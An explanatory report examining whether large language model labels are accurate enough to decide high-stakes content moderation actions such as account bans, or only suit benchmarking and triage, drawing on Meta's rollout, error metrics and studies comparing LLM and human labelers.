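# Whether LLM Labels Are Fit for High-Stakes Content Moderation Decisions

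## What LLM labels are and what they are used to decide

Content moderation means deciding which posts may stay on an online platform, who gets to see them and what happens to people who break the rules. Paid reviewers have long shared this work with trained classifiers, programs that learn a category such as "toxic" from thousands of examples that people have sorted by hand. Large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose text systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now do part of this work too. An LLM can apply a rule written in ordinary English without a training set made for that rule. An LLM label is the category an LLM assigns to an item, such as "hate speech" or "not hate speech". A labeler is any person, trained classifier or LLM that assigns labels.

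A label has an effect only when someone acts on it, so the accuracy it needs depends on how it is used. A "hate speech" label that is accurate enough for a researcher's spreadsheet may be far too inaccurate to justify closing an account that a family relies on for income. People who run and study moderation disagree about which uses the labels are fit for. Some would let the labels decide outright. Others would use them only for benchmarking (comparing systems on a fixed set of test posts) and triage (ordering or routing items for human review without deciding their outcome). Between these positions, some would automate the clear cases and leave the rest to people.

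### From a post to an action

In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, a study of 1.25 million comments from news sites, Yue and Vance (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 the reply "I recommend you also read this awesome article". The prompt contained the comment, some definitions and a question that human raters had already answered about the same comments. The question allowed four answers: very toxic, toxic, hard to say, and not toxic. A platform would use its own written policy in place of that question. Haiku's answer, "toxic", is the label, and it is plainly wrong. The answer changed to "not toxic" when "they" replaced "you".

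Researchers and platforms often want a score as well as a verdict, because a verdict alone can't be adjusted. The score measures how strongly the labeler leans toward "violating". They can ask the model for a rating from 0 to 100 or, with an open model, whose internal probabilities anyone can inspect, read off the probability of the "toxic" answers. Someone then has to pick a threshold, the score above which the system flags an item. Yue and Vance first set the threshold at a probability of one half for a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the model flagged 57% of the news comments. Human raters had called 7.6% of them toxic, and the researchers could match that rate by changing only the threshold. A decision is threshold-sensitive when a small change in the threshold would change the decision for many items.

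A score of 0.9 can be safely read as a 90% chance that the post breaks the rule only if the labeler is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

In the last step, the platform, not the model, chooses the action. A flag may have no visible effect, hide the post, or add a strike to the author's record. It may also trigger escalation, which passes the item from the automated system to a human reviewer. Not every post reaches an LLM. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* that running a large model on everything is often too slow and expensive for a big platform, so smaller classifiers screen most posts and the LLM handles ambiguous cases, such as sarcasm. Human raters are also most likely to disagree on these cases.

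### Counting the errors

Researchers decide whether Haiku's answer is wrong by comparing it with the gold label, the human label that serves as the reference. The gold label is usually a majority vote of raters or an expert's verdict. In the news comments, a comment counted as toxic when at least half of its raters said it was. Two thirds of the comments had four raters, so two votes were enough to label those comments toxic.

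The table shows an invented labeler at work on 100 posts, of which 10 really break the rule.

| | Gold label: violating | Gold label: harmless | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9 (false positives) | 17 (precision 8/17 = 47%) |
| Not flagged | 2 (misses) | 81 | 83 |
| All posts | 10 (miss rate 2/10 = 20%) | 90 (false-positive rate 9/90 = 10%) | 100 (agreement 89%, kappa 0.53) |

Each measure divides by a different total, and readers of moderation statistics most often go wrong by overlooking this. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the labeler flags, and the miss rate is the share of violating posts that it lets through. Precision is the share of flagged posts that violate the rule. Here the false-positive rate is 10%, yet more than half of the flagged posts are harmless.

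This labeler matches the gold label on 89 of the 100 posts, but a labeler that never flagged anything would match it on 90, so raw agreement can make a labeler look better than it is. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance. If the labeler had flagged its 17 posts at random, it would have agreed with the gold label on about 76.4 posts. It agreed on 89, which is 12.6 more than chance out of a possible 23.6, so its kappa is 12.6/23.6, or 0.53. A labeler that never flags anything gets 0, and a perfect one gets 1. For comparison, when Yue and Vance had Haiku rate a sample of the news comments from 0 to 100 and flagged as many as the raters had called toxic, kappa was 0.31.

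The figures in the table also depend on the base rate, the share of all items that violate the rule. A base rate of ten in a hundred is high for a platform. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram at 0.09% to 0.11%, where prevalence is a base rate weighted by views. If one post in a thousand breaks a rule and the labeler has the same error rates as in the table, it will flag about 125 harmless posts for every violating one it catches, so its precision will be below 1%. A labeler that does well on a balanced test set can therefore be useless or even harmful on a live feed, where violations are much rarer.

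### Why the categories are social

Deciding whether a post is harassment takes knowledge of norms, context and intent, while the text alone is enough to tell whether it contains a phone number. Sorting posts into categories that require such knowledge is socially grounded classification. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) lists what can change the meaning of a sentence: the conversation around it, the community's norms, the speaker, the target and the relationship between the two.

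Whether a slur is an attack can depend on who says it. A gay man may reclaim a slur that strangers have shouted at him by using it to greet his friends. A labeler that receives only the sentence cannot distinguish this greeting from an attack by a stranger.

Whether a quoted threat is harmful depends on why someone repeats it. In September 2026, the writer Sam Illingworth posted a TikTok video warning about a trend in which people shared sinister images of the Cat in the Hat outside homes and schools, some with threats. *Your Own Record Will Not Save You* (Illingworth, 2026) recounts that TikTok removed the video for violating its guidelines, and that Illingworth never found out whether a person or a machine had made the decision. Either could have made the mistake, because the video did contain threats and only its purpose made it harmless.

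"I'm going to kill you" can be a joke when said to a friend who has just given away the end of a film, but a serious threat when it comes from a former partner. Telling the two apart depends on the history between the people involved, which may not appear anywhere on the platform. Tone also matters. Kath and colleagues cite the sentence "Sorry, I cannot do it for you", which listeners can hear as neutral or abusive depending on the delivery.

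More context would settle some of these cases but not all, since people who know the same facts can still disagree about whether a joke went too far. Norms also differ between communities, so a labeler may treat some of them unfairly. A labeler has measurement invariance if it applies the same standard to every group it judges. A labeler that treats a community's ordinary slang as hostile lacks measurement invariance, even if its average accuracy is high.

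### What the labels decide

The lowest-stakes use is ranking classifiers on a benchmark that treats LLM labels as the correct answers. In a test set of 10,000 posts, one wrong label changes a classifier's measured accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. No user notices, and anyone with the posts can correct the label. Errors in the same direction are more serious because they do not cancel out and can favor one classifier over another.

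To estimate prevalence, a platform similarly labels a sample of what people viewed and calculates how much of it broke the rules. One wrong label again hardly matters, but a change in labeling habits can look like a change in prevalence. Instagram's prevalence figure for adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to the range given above, and Meta attributed the apparent rise to new reviewer training and workflows, which changed how people labeled the samples. The public and regulators may draw the wrong conclusion from such an error, and they usually can't relabel the sample as the platform can, because they don't have it. Meta has said that AI tools will help with this measurement in its next reports.

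Ordering a review queue is the first use in which a particular person can get hurt, though indirectly. A reviewer who finds a harmless post near the top loses a minute and corrects the error, but a dangerous post near the bottom goes uncorrected until someone reaches it. In *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that Meta had failed to review two clear threats against a journalist swiftly, which left her exposed for a prolonged period. The Board did not blame a label for the delay, but a badly ordered queue would do the same damage.

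When a label is used to hide a post, no person makes the decision, at least at first. If the post is harmless, the person who posted it loses an audience, and a post about a protest or election may no longer have one by the time it is restored. If the labeler misses a real attack, the post stays up and its target remains exposed to it. Users whose posts are hidden can appeal to the platform. On Meta's services, a few cases go on to the Oversight Board, which can overturn the company's decision on a post. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes those rulings as binding. But the Board selects its cases, so most users have no further appeal after the platform's own.

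Account bans depend partly on decisions about posts. Under its *Account Integrity* policy, Meta disables an account after continued violations, or after one that poses a severe safety risk, so several wrong labels on posts can add up to a ban. People can lose their livelihood as a result. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business on Facebook and Instagram with nearly a million followers, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026). Meta flagged the accounts for deletion in March 2026, citing its rules on fraud and deception, then denied her appeal and told her that she could not request another review. Meta replied that its older tools had made all five of the bans that the *New York Times* raised with it. The episode therefore shows the harm a wrongful ban can do, but it isn't evidence of how often LLM labels cause one.

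It should be clearer who can reverse a ban. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says people make the final decision on such appeals, but The Next Web describes the rejection of Hanson's appeal as automated. Outside review has barely begun, as the journalist's case was the Oversight Board's first about a permanent ban. The Board upheld that ban but objected that, for the gravest violations, Meta had no option between permanently disabling an account and relying on its ordinary strikes system.

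Reporting a person to the police has the most serious consequences. US companies must report child sexual exploitation that they detect to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes the reports on to police. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million reports in the last quarter of 2025. Officers have to look into every tip, and TechStory reported testimony in a New Mexico court that most tips were of little value. The officers complained of missing images and unreadable text, which are different faults from a wrong label, but officers would have to look into wrongly labeled tips too. A wrong label could also put an innocent person under a police investigation that the platform could not close, even if it restored the person's account. Meta says that people handle the decision to inform law enforcement.

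A decision is high-stakes if an error would seriously harm a person and be hard to undo. Bans and police reports are the clearest examples. Whether a decision is high-stakes is separate from how sensitive it is to the threshold. A prevalence estimate can change greatly with the threshold without seriously harming anyone, while a ban for an explicit, repeated death threat may be high-stakes and yet be the same at any sensible threshold.

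### How LLMs came to label posts

For most of the past decade, the best-known automated labeler was a trained classifier, Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Perspective took a short text and returned a toxicity score between 0 and 1. It was free, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, with the *New York Times* and Vox Media among the publishers that used it. Hartmann and colleagues explain that a score of 0.7 did not mean a 70% chance of toxicity in practice, because Jigsaw had scaled the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, unlike real comment sections. Researchers still used ad hoc thresholds such as 0.7 to classify texts as toxic, and often did not report the threshold.

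Many platforms rushed into automated moderation in the first weeks of the pandemic in 2020, as York and McSherry (2026) recall in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*. The idea of using a general-purpose chatbot for the labeling came three years later. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) gave 6,183 tweets and news articles, with the same instructions, to ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) and to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average and cost less than a third of a cent per label, roughly a thirtieth of the workers' price. Other comparisons from that year had similar results. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) lists one in which GPT-3.5 beat crowd workers on one task and matched them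 on two, and another in which GPT-4 did better than human annotators at labeling political tweets.

The models behind these results are long out of date, so their scores show little about what current ones can do. The tasks also differed from moderation. In the study by Gilardi and colleagues, ChatGPT sorted tweets by relevance, topic, stance and framing, but did not judge whether any were hateful, even though much of the material was about content moderation. The researchers also measured accuracy only on texts where two trained annotators had agreed, which left out the disputed cases that cause most of the trouble in moderation.

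Perspective stopped taking new users in February 2026 and shuts down on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. LLMs are already used in live enforcement at Meta, where they had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June 2026, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026).

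## The case for letting LLM labels decide

Supporters of letting LLM labels decide accept that some labels will be wrong, and would hand a decision to an LLM once it makes that decision better than the platform's existing reviewers and classifiers. Meta has adopted this standard and says it deploys new AI systems only after they have consistently outperformed its current methods in tests. By that standard, a list of an LLM's absurd removals proves little, because human reviewers make absurd removals too.

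### The limits of human review

Human reviewers often disagree about the same post. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may check a sampled removal, with a third breaking any tie, and that these checkers also sometimes make mistakes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports that the majority verdict of three Pinterest reviewers differed measurably from a single reviewer's. A user who asks for a human decision therefore gets the opinion of whichever reviewer picks up the post.

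No person reviews most posts. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Facebook and Instagram users produced hundreds of billions of items in three months, or more than two billion a day. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) studied the 375 million public tweets posted on Twitter, now X, on one day in September 2022. It estimated that about 225,000 original tweets in eight languages were hateful, and found that 80% of hateful tweets were still online five months later. In a simulation where reviewers worked through an AI-ranked list, Twitter's reported staff could have prevented only about a quarter of users' exposure to hate. Supporters of automation conclude that if LLMs did not make these decisions, most posts would get no decision.

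However, volume alone does not force a platform to let the labels decide. In the same simulation, Twitter could have prevented 80% of the exposure to English-language hate for about 1.3% of its annual revenue by having more reviewers work from the top of the list. Tonneau and colleagues therefore blame the shortage of reviewers on spending choices and would leave the decisions to people.

Reviewing also injures the people who do it. A former Facebook moderator explained in *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from Australia's RMIT University, that a user can scroll past a disturbing video, but a moderator has to watch it to the end and find the exact point where it breaks a rule. At one consultancy, 140 former moderators were diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. Meta lets reviewers blur images and remove the color, but a recent Australian study questioned whether this works.

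This is a strong reason to automate the review of graphic violence. It applies less to disputed jokes and reclaimed slurs, although RMIT also reports that some moderators drifted toward extreme views after reading hate speech and misinformation every day. Automation also doesn't necessarily help the workers it spares, because they may lose their jobs. In February 2026, Meta ended a contract, leaving more than 1,000 Kenyan annotators without jobs, and in July TikTok announced plans to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, largely in trust and safety.

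### One rulebook for every post

An LLM doesn't need a training set for each rule, so a platform can change a rule by rewriting the prompt. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) describes this approach, known as policy-as-prompt, as a way to spend less effort preparing data. A platform could amend a clause in the evening and apply it to every post the next morning, without retraining thousands of reviewers.

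The rulebooks are also long. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports about 26,000 words in Meta's policies, 11,000 in TikTok's, 9,000 in X's and 3,000 in Bluesky's. A human reviewer has to remember the relevant parts, while an LLM can receive the whole text with every post.

The researchers then tested whether the policy text made a difference by giving several models Bluesky posts, first with only short descriptions of the forbidden categories, then with the reasons behind the policy and the detailed rules added. The detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged. They also raised F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of violations caught, by up to 25%. But Llama Guard, a model trained for safety work, scored 0.14 on random posts, against 0.44 for the general model it was built from,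 and it still scored lower when given the full policy.

A clause in the prompt may still have no effect on the decisions. When Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to cite the rules behind their decisions, the models never cited about 40% of the 177 rules. Some of those rules may not have applied to the sample. Even so, a platform that changes its policy overnight can't know that its decisions have changed until it tests the new wording on posts that the wording should affect.

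Supporters also value having one model apply the same policy text everywhere. According to Meta, its newer systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, while its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. A model may still judge content poorly in a language it covers, and its mistake will recur in every similar post, while a human reviewer's affects only that reviewer's queue. Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *AI vs. Human Moderators* that all six models they tested classed a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug, alcohol or tobacco content.

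Ordinary software faults spread in the same way. Late in 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives on Meta's services, although the company did not connect it with LLMs. Supporters can fairly reply that a shared error is easier to correct, since one fix reaches every post.

### Meta's shift

In January 2025, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that automatically scanning for every kind of violation had led to too many mistakes, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. The company cut back on such scanning, but it began using LLMs for the modest task of removing posts from the review queue when it was sure they broke no rule.

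In March 2026, in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) announced a much larger role for LLMs. It said it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. In early tests, the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught, and helped cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%.

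Even Meta would leave police reports and appeals against disabled accounts to people rather than to LLM labels. But a system could still disable an account before any person had looked at it, because a person would step in only on appeal.

The *Financial Times* reported in June that LLMs had already taken over about half of the review requests that would otherwise have gone to people, which are only part of Meta's moderation. Meta wanted to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* says that Meta plans to replace 90% of its content moderation, without mentioning that the target covers only some types of content.

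Summaries of the *Financial Times* report disagree about when LLMs took over half of Meta's moderation requests. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says 2025. A Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), attributes the figure to four people familiar with the matter and dates it to "this year", meaning 2026. The later date is more likely, because Meta still described its advanced enforcement systems as an experiment in March 2026.

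Meta's motive is also disputed. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), the newspaper's sources expected savings of billions of dollars a year, which would help pay for Meta's investment in AI. Meta denies that cost is the reason and cites quality instead.

### The 13% claim

Meta's main evidence on quality is a comparison with its own reviewers. The company told the *Guardian* in November that, on average, its AI systems "make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). They also find 10% more actual violations.

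If both figures hold, the gain is real, because a platform couldn't achieve both improvements just by flagging more or fewer posts. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, an AI system with Meta's figures would remove 990 violating posts and 87 harmless ones. Precision would rise from 90% to about 92%, so roughly one removal in twelve would still be wrong.

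The starting figure of 100 mistakes is invented, since Meta has not published the reviewers' error rate. Meta also has not said exactly what it counts as a mistake, which matters because a labeler can have high overall accuracy and still make one kind of error much more often than another. In the benchmark *Safety-Flag* (2026), the small OpenAI model GPT-5.4 mini had a competitive overall score but failed to flag nearly a fifth of the harmful content.

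It is also unclear who decided which answers were right. Meta says it compares AI decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If those reviewers' decisions were counted as the correct answers for the 13% figure, the LLMs agreed with Meta's experts more often than its ordinary reviewers did. That is useful to know, but it doesn't prove that LLMs outperform the experts. heise online adds that the models' training data included reviewers' earlier decisions on appeals. A test that drew on similar decisions would favor the models.

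By June, Meta had also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark for moderation. The 13% and 10% figures appear in the June reports and again in the November statement, where Meta attributed them to its "latest tests". Meta has not said which model produced them.

The results that Meta published in March cover scams, impersonation, account takeovers and sexual solicitation. In several of these areas, a suspicious web address or a login from a new place can help identify a violation. The results don't cover hate speech or harassment, where the decision depends much more on context and intent. An average across all policies could be high because the easier categories are common, and Meta has given no breakdown by policy or language.

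Meta's regular reports provide only part of the missing information. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) lists precision at the end of June as about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Social Media Today had quoted 90% from before the shift, so removals overall have not become noticeably less accurate. But precision combines the decisions of people, classifiers and LLMs, and it leaves out missed violations.

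The same mistakes look far rarer when Meta divides them by everything users post. In March, Meta said it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in a quarter. That content came to at least 200 billion items, so a rate of 0.1% would mean at least 200 million wrongful removals.

The best public sign of a benefit is a drop in the share of Facebook views that went to adult nudity and sexual activity, from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits LLMs with the drop, but some of it could come from a change in measurement, since the company had said it would start using AI to measure prevalence in the same report.

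Meta could settle many of these questions by publishing its tests. The Oversight Board's four co-chairs asked it to do so within days of the March announcement. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in neglected languages, and wanted the public to see how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

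### What Meta's employees describe

Employees who spoke to the *Guardian* in November 2026 described a worse system than Meta's averages suggest. They said the AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should have stayed up. Users then find it harder to get the mistake corrected. One employee said that even people who know someone at Meta have trouble reaching anyone who can help, especially with a highly nuanced case.

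The remaining staff spoke of "skeleton teams". Harrison Dupré writes that some teams are down to two thirds or even half of their former staff, while bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) says that some have lost half or two thirds. The bdnews24 article also cites the group Repro Uncensored, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's services in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. That count could have risen because more people reported their cases, and neither article traces the takedowns to LLM labels.

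Meta replied that everyone on its platforms is subject to the same rules, that claims of political bias are baseless and that users can appeal. It also cited the 13% figure, but an average can't show whether a complaint about particular languages is justified. If reviewers made 80 mistakes on English posts and 20 on posts in other languages, an LLM that made 57 and 30 on the same posts would make 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more in other languages.

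The employees' evidence has limits too. They see the errors that reach them, not a random sample of cases, and their colleagues are losing jobs to the systems they criticize. Their account can't show that LLMs make more mistakes than people did, but it does give Meta a good reason to publish separate error rates for each language.

### Comparisons with professional reviewers

Outside Meta, direct comparisons are scarce. Levi and colleagues at the company Zefr had professional reviewers and six models check 1,500 social media videos for content that advertisers might want to avoid. The reviewers reached an F1 of 0.98, and the best models, two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.91. The reviewers cost $974, and the cheaper Gemini version cost $28. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught slightly more of the risky videos than the reviewers did, but its precision was 84%, compared with 98% for the reviewers.

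The comparison favored the reviewers because the models were graded against the reviewers' own labels, a sample of which a senior colleague had checked. A model's label could therefore count as an error even when it was defensible. The models were also far less capable than today's. The stakes were low, since a false positive here keeps an advertisement off a video, and an advertiser might accept more false positives at a thirty-fifth of the price.

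Majumdar and colleagues tested newer models on a task closer to moderation. Two of the researchers independently labeled 4,000 Bluesky posts, and a third settled disagreements. They compared the results with the labels from Bluesky's mix of automated tools and human moderators. On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 caught 67% of the violations, while Bluesky's system caught only 12%. None of the main models flagged anything in a separate set of 1,000 posts from verified organizations, such as news outlets and universities.

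These figures support the argument from volume more than the claim that LLMs have better judgment. Bluesky's moderators had probably never seen most of the posts that its system missed, so the test does not show how they would have judged them. The random sample also contained fewer than thirty violations, so the percentages are rough. Still, Bluesky's system flagged no harmless posts in that sample, while 45% of Gemini 3.5's flags and 69% of GPT-5.6's were wrong. Gemini would find over five times as many violations as Bluesky does now, but if its labels alone decided removals, nearly half of them would be mistakes.

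## The case for limiting LLM labels to benchmarking and triage

People who would limit LLM labels to benchmarking and triage argue that the same mistakes do less harm in some uses than in others. This argument doesn't depend on human reviewers making fewer mistakes. An LLM can mislabel many posts and still correctly identify the better of two classifiers, because the comparison draws on thousands of labels and many of the errors cancel out. A ban depends on the labels of one person's posts, so a single error may lead to a wrongful ban. A platform may therefore use the labels to compare classifiers and order a review queue, but it should not let a label alone decide what happens to a person.

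### How a ranking survives wrong labels

Suppose a platform tests three classifiers by having them sort 100 posts into hateful and harmless. A is right on 90 of them, B on 80 and C on 70. The platform doesn't know this, because its only labels come from an LLM that is wrong on 20 of the posts. The platform can only count how often each classifier matches the LLM.

With two categories, a classifier matches a wrong LLM label only by making the same mistake. Its accuracy measured against LLM labels is therefore its true accuracy, minus the LLM's error rate, plus twice the share of posts that both get wrong. The LLM's error rate lowers every classifier's score by the same amount, so only differences in shared errors can change how the classifiers rank.

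| Classifier | True accuracy | Unrelated errors: shared with LLM | Unrelated errors: measured accuracy | Related errors: shared with LLM | Related errors: measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2 | 74% | 0 | 70% |
| B | 80% | 4 | 68% | 10 | 80% |
| C | 70% | 6 | 62% | 20 | 90% |

If the LLM's mistakes are unrelated to the classifiers', about a fifth of each classifier's errors fall on posts that the LLM also mislabeled. The ranking is then correct, although every score is too low and the gaps between scores shrink from 10 points to 6.

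Now suppose that all 20 of the LLM's errors are friendly uses of reclaimed slurs that it labeled as hate. C makes the same 20 mistakes, B makes half of them and A makes none. The LLM is as accurate as before, but its labels now rank the classifiers in reverse order, and a platform that relied on that ranking would deploy the worst one.

*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that wrong labels are certain to preserve every possible comparison only if errors are equally likely on every post and every category. With two categories, the error rate must also be below one half. Errors in hate speech labels aren't equally likely on every post, since a sarcastic joke is much easier to mislabel than an explicit threat. A particular ranking may still be right, but someone has to check it.

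### Poor labels, good rankings

*Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?* (Piot, Otero and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence for this position. The study, presented at the language resources conference LREC in May 2026, used about 39,000 social media posts from three datasets: 9,906 from DETESTS, which is in Spanish, 20,109 from HateXplain, which is in English, and a subset of 9,133 from Measuring Hate Speech, also in English. Three people had labeled each post, and their majority vote served as the gold label. In each dataset, 26% to 29% of the posts were hateful.

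The three LLMs were Meta's Llama 3.1, Mistral's Nemo and a version of Llama 3.1 that DeepSeek had retrained on the output of its reasoning model. The prompt described each LLM as a content moderation system that had to answer "True" if a message contained hate speech and "False" if it didn't. It included no definition of hate speech and no examples.

| | DETESTS | HateXplain | Measuring Hate Speech |
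|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa among the human raters | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Kappa with the human majority: Nemo | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Kappa with the human majority: Llama | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Kappa with the human majority: DeepSeek | 0.04 | 0.005 | −0.02 |
| Rank correlation (tau): Nemo | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Rank correlation (tau): Llama | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Rank correlation (tau): DeepSeek | 0.89 | 0.42 | −0.75 |

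Nemo's labels agreed modestly with human labels, while Llama's and DeepSeek's agreement with them was barely above chance. A majority vote of the three LLMs had kappas of 0.02 to 0.07, lower than Nemo's alone. Llama and DeepSeek are closely related models that often gave the same label, so they could outvote Nemo.

The study's error counts seem inconsistent with these kappas. Llama reportedly missed 2,794 hateful HateXplain posts and wrongly flagged 691 harmless ones. Over the whole dataset, those counts would give a kappa of about 0.54, not 0.03, so either the counts cover only part of the data or one of the figures is wrong.

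Kappa counts every disagreement as an error, although people can disagree about hate speech in good faith. Piot and colleagues therefore tried a second measure, cross-replication reliability (xRR). *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) introduced the measure and used it to compare groups of raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur who had judged the same facial expressions. Piot and colleagues used it to compare the group of three people with the group of three LLMs.

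To compute xRR, the researcher pairs each person's label on a post with each LLM's label on the same post, making nine pairs per post, and finds the share of pairs across the dataset that disagree. Pairing people's labels with LLM labels from any two posts gives the share expected to disagree by chance. Cross-kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the first share to the second. The researcher then normalizes cross-kappa by dividing it by the square root of the product of the people's agreement with one another and the LLMs' agreement with one another. This keeps disagreement within each group from counting against the match between the groups.

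The normalized results were 0.36 for DETESTS and 0.41 for each English dataset, which Piot and colleagues read as a partial match with human labeling patterns. Much of each score comes from the normalization, which divides the cross-kappa by the square root of the product of human agreement and LLM agreement. On HateXplain, agreement was 0.51 among the humans and 0.24 among the LLMs, so the divisor is about 0.35 and a normalized score of 0.41 implies a cross-kappa of only about 0.15. For a given cross-kappa, the LLMs would score even higher if they agreed less with one another.

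xRR also assumes that the raters within a group are interchangeable, which Nemo and the two Llama relatives clearly were not. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of group agreement that makes the same assumption, was slightly negative for the LLMs on both English datasets, so using it in the formula would require the square root of a negative number. xRR therefore offers little support for the labels.

LLM labels seemed much better at ranking classifiers than at matching individual human labels. Piot and colleagues started with an imaginary classifier that matched the human majority perfectly, then made worse versions by randomly flipping more and more of its answers. They scored every version against the human labels and against each LLM's labels, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of classifier pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite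 order, so 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. Nemo's labels put at least 97% of the pairs in the right order, even though its kappa was only about 0.3.

However, the design made a good result very likely. Random flips are unrelated to an LLM's own mistakes, which is the favorable case in the worked example. On average, the ranking will be right as long as the LLM does slightly better than chance. DeepSeek's ranking was reversed on the one dataset where its kappa was below zero. Real classifiers can share an LLM's mistakes, for instance by treating every slur as hate, and this experiment could not show how much damage that does.

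Piot and colleagues write that carefully selected LLM labels "can support model comparison and evaluation audits when human labels are scarce", provided that someone has verified the correlation on the target dataset. That check still requires people to label some of the data. The labels are suitable only for ranking classifiers, not for estimating their scores, because F1 measured against Llama and DeepSeek labels was 0.34 to 0.37 too low on average. Piot and colleagues do not endorse replacing human annotators, and they did not test triage.

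The stated limitations are that the study covers only two languages, uses a yes-or-no question and a single simple prompt, and tests few models. According to the ethics statement, misclassification can cause harm, and both human and machine judgments can be biased.

### Rankings of real systems

*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay and Craswell, 2024) found that LLM labels of document relevance ranked 77 search entries from 19 teams much as human labels did. This supports the ranking argument better than random label flips do, because real systems make their own kinds of mistakes.

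A high overall correlation can still hide errors at the top of a ranking, where a buyer chooses. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2024), an earlier study co-written by two of Piot's co-authors, shows this for search engines. Rankings based on GPT-4's labels correlated with those based on human labels at a tau of 0.62 to 0.90, but agreement was usually lower on measures that give more weight to the best systems, and a few systems moved by more than 40 places. GPT-4's labels also produced significant differences between 36% to 72% of the pairs of systems that did not differ significantly under human labels, even with equal numbers of search queries. The human and GPT-4 labels covered different queries, which may explain part of the mismatch.

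Shared errors may also have affected a comparison of hate speech detectors. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, tested detectors on 10,953 machine-written texts and took most of the labels from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. OpenAI's own detector, omni-Moderation, came first with an F1 of 0.891, well ahead of the open detector TweetHate at 0.824. On an older set of texts with human labels, TweetHate had been narrowly ahead, by 0.844 to 0.838. Becker and colleagues think the ranking probably changed because the labeler and omni-Moderation both rely on OpenAI models. The texts also differed, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

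*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on multiple-choice questions, an LLM judge tends to overrate models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and to underrate stronger ones. A weaker model gets credit for wrong answers that match the judge's, while a stronger one loses credit on questions it answered correctly but the judge got wrong.

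Newer models don't reliably solve the problem. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers that users had voted on. The rank correlation (tau) between each model's ranking of nine chatbots and the users' ranking ranged from 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 reached only 0.67. Users' votes express taste, so this doesn't mean Opus judged badly, but a platform that wanted to predict the users' ranking would have done better with the smaller Haiku.

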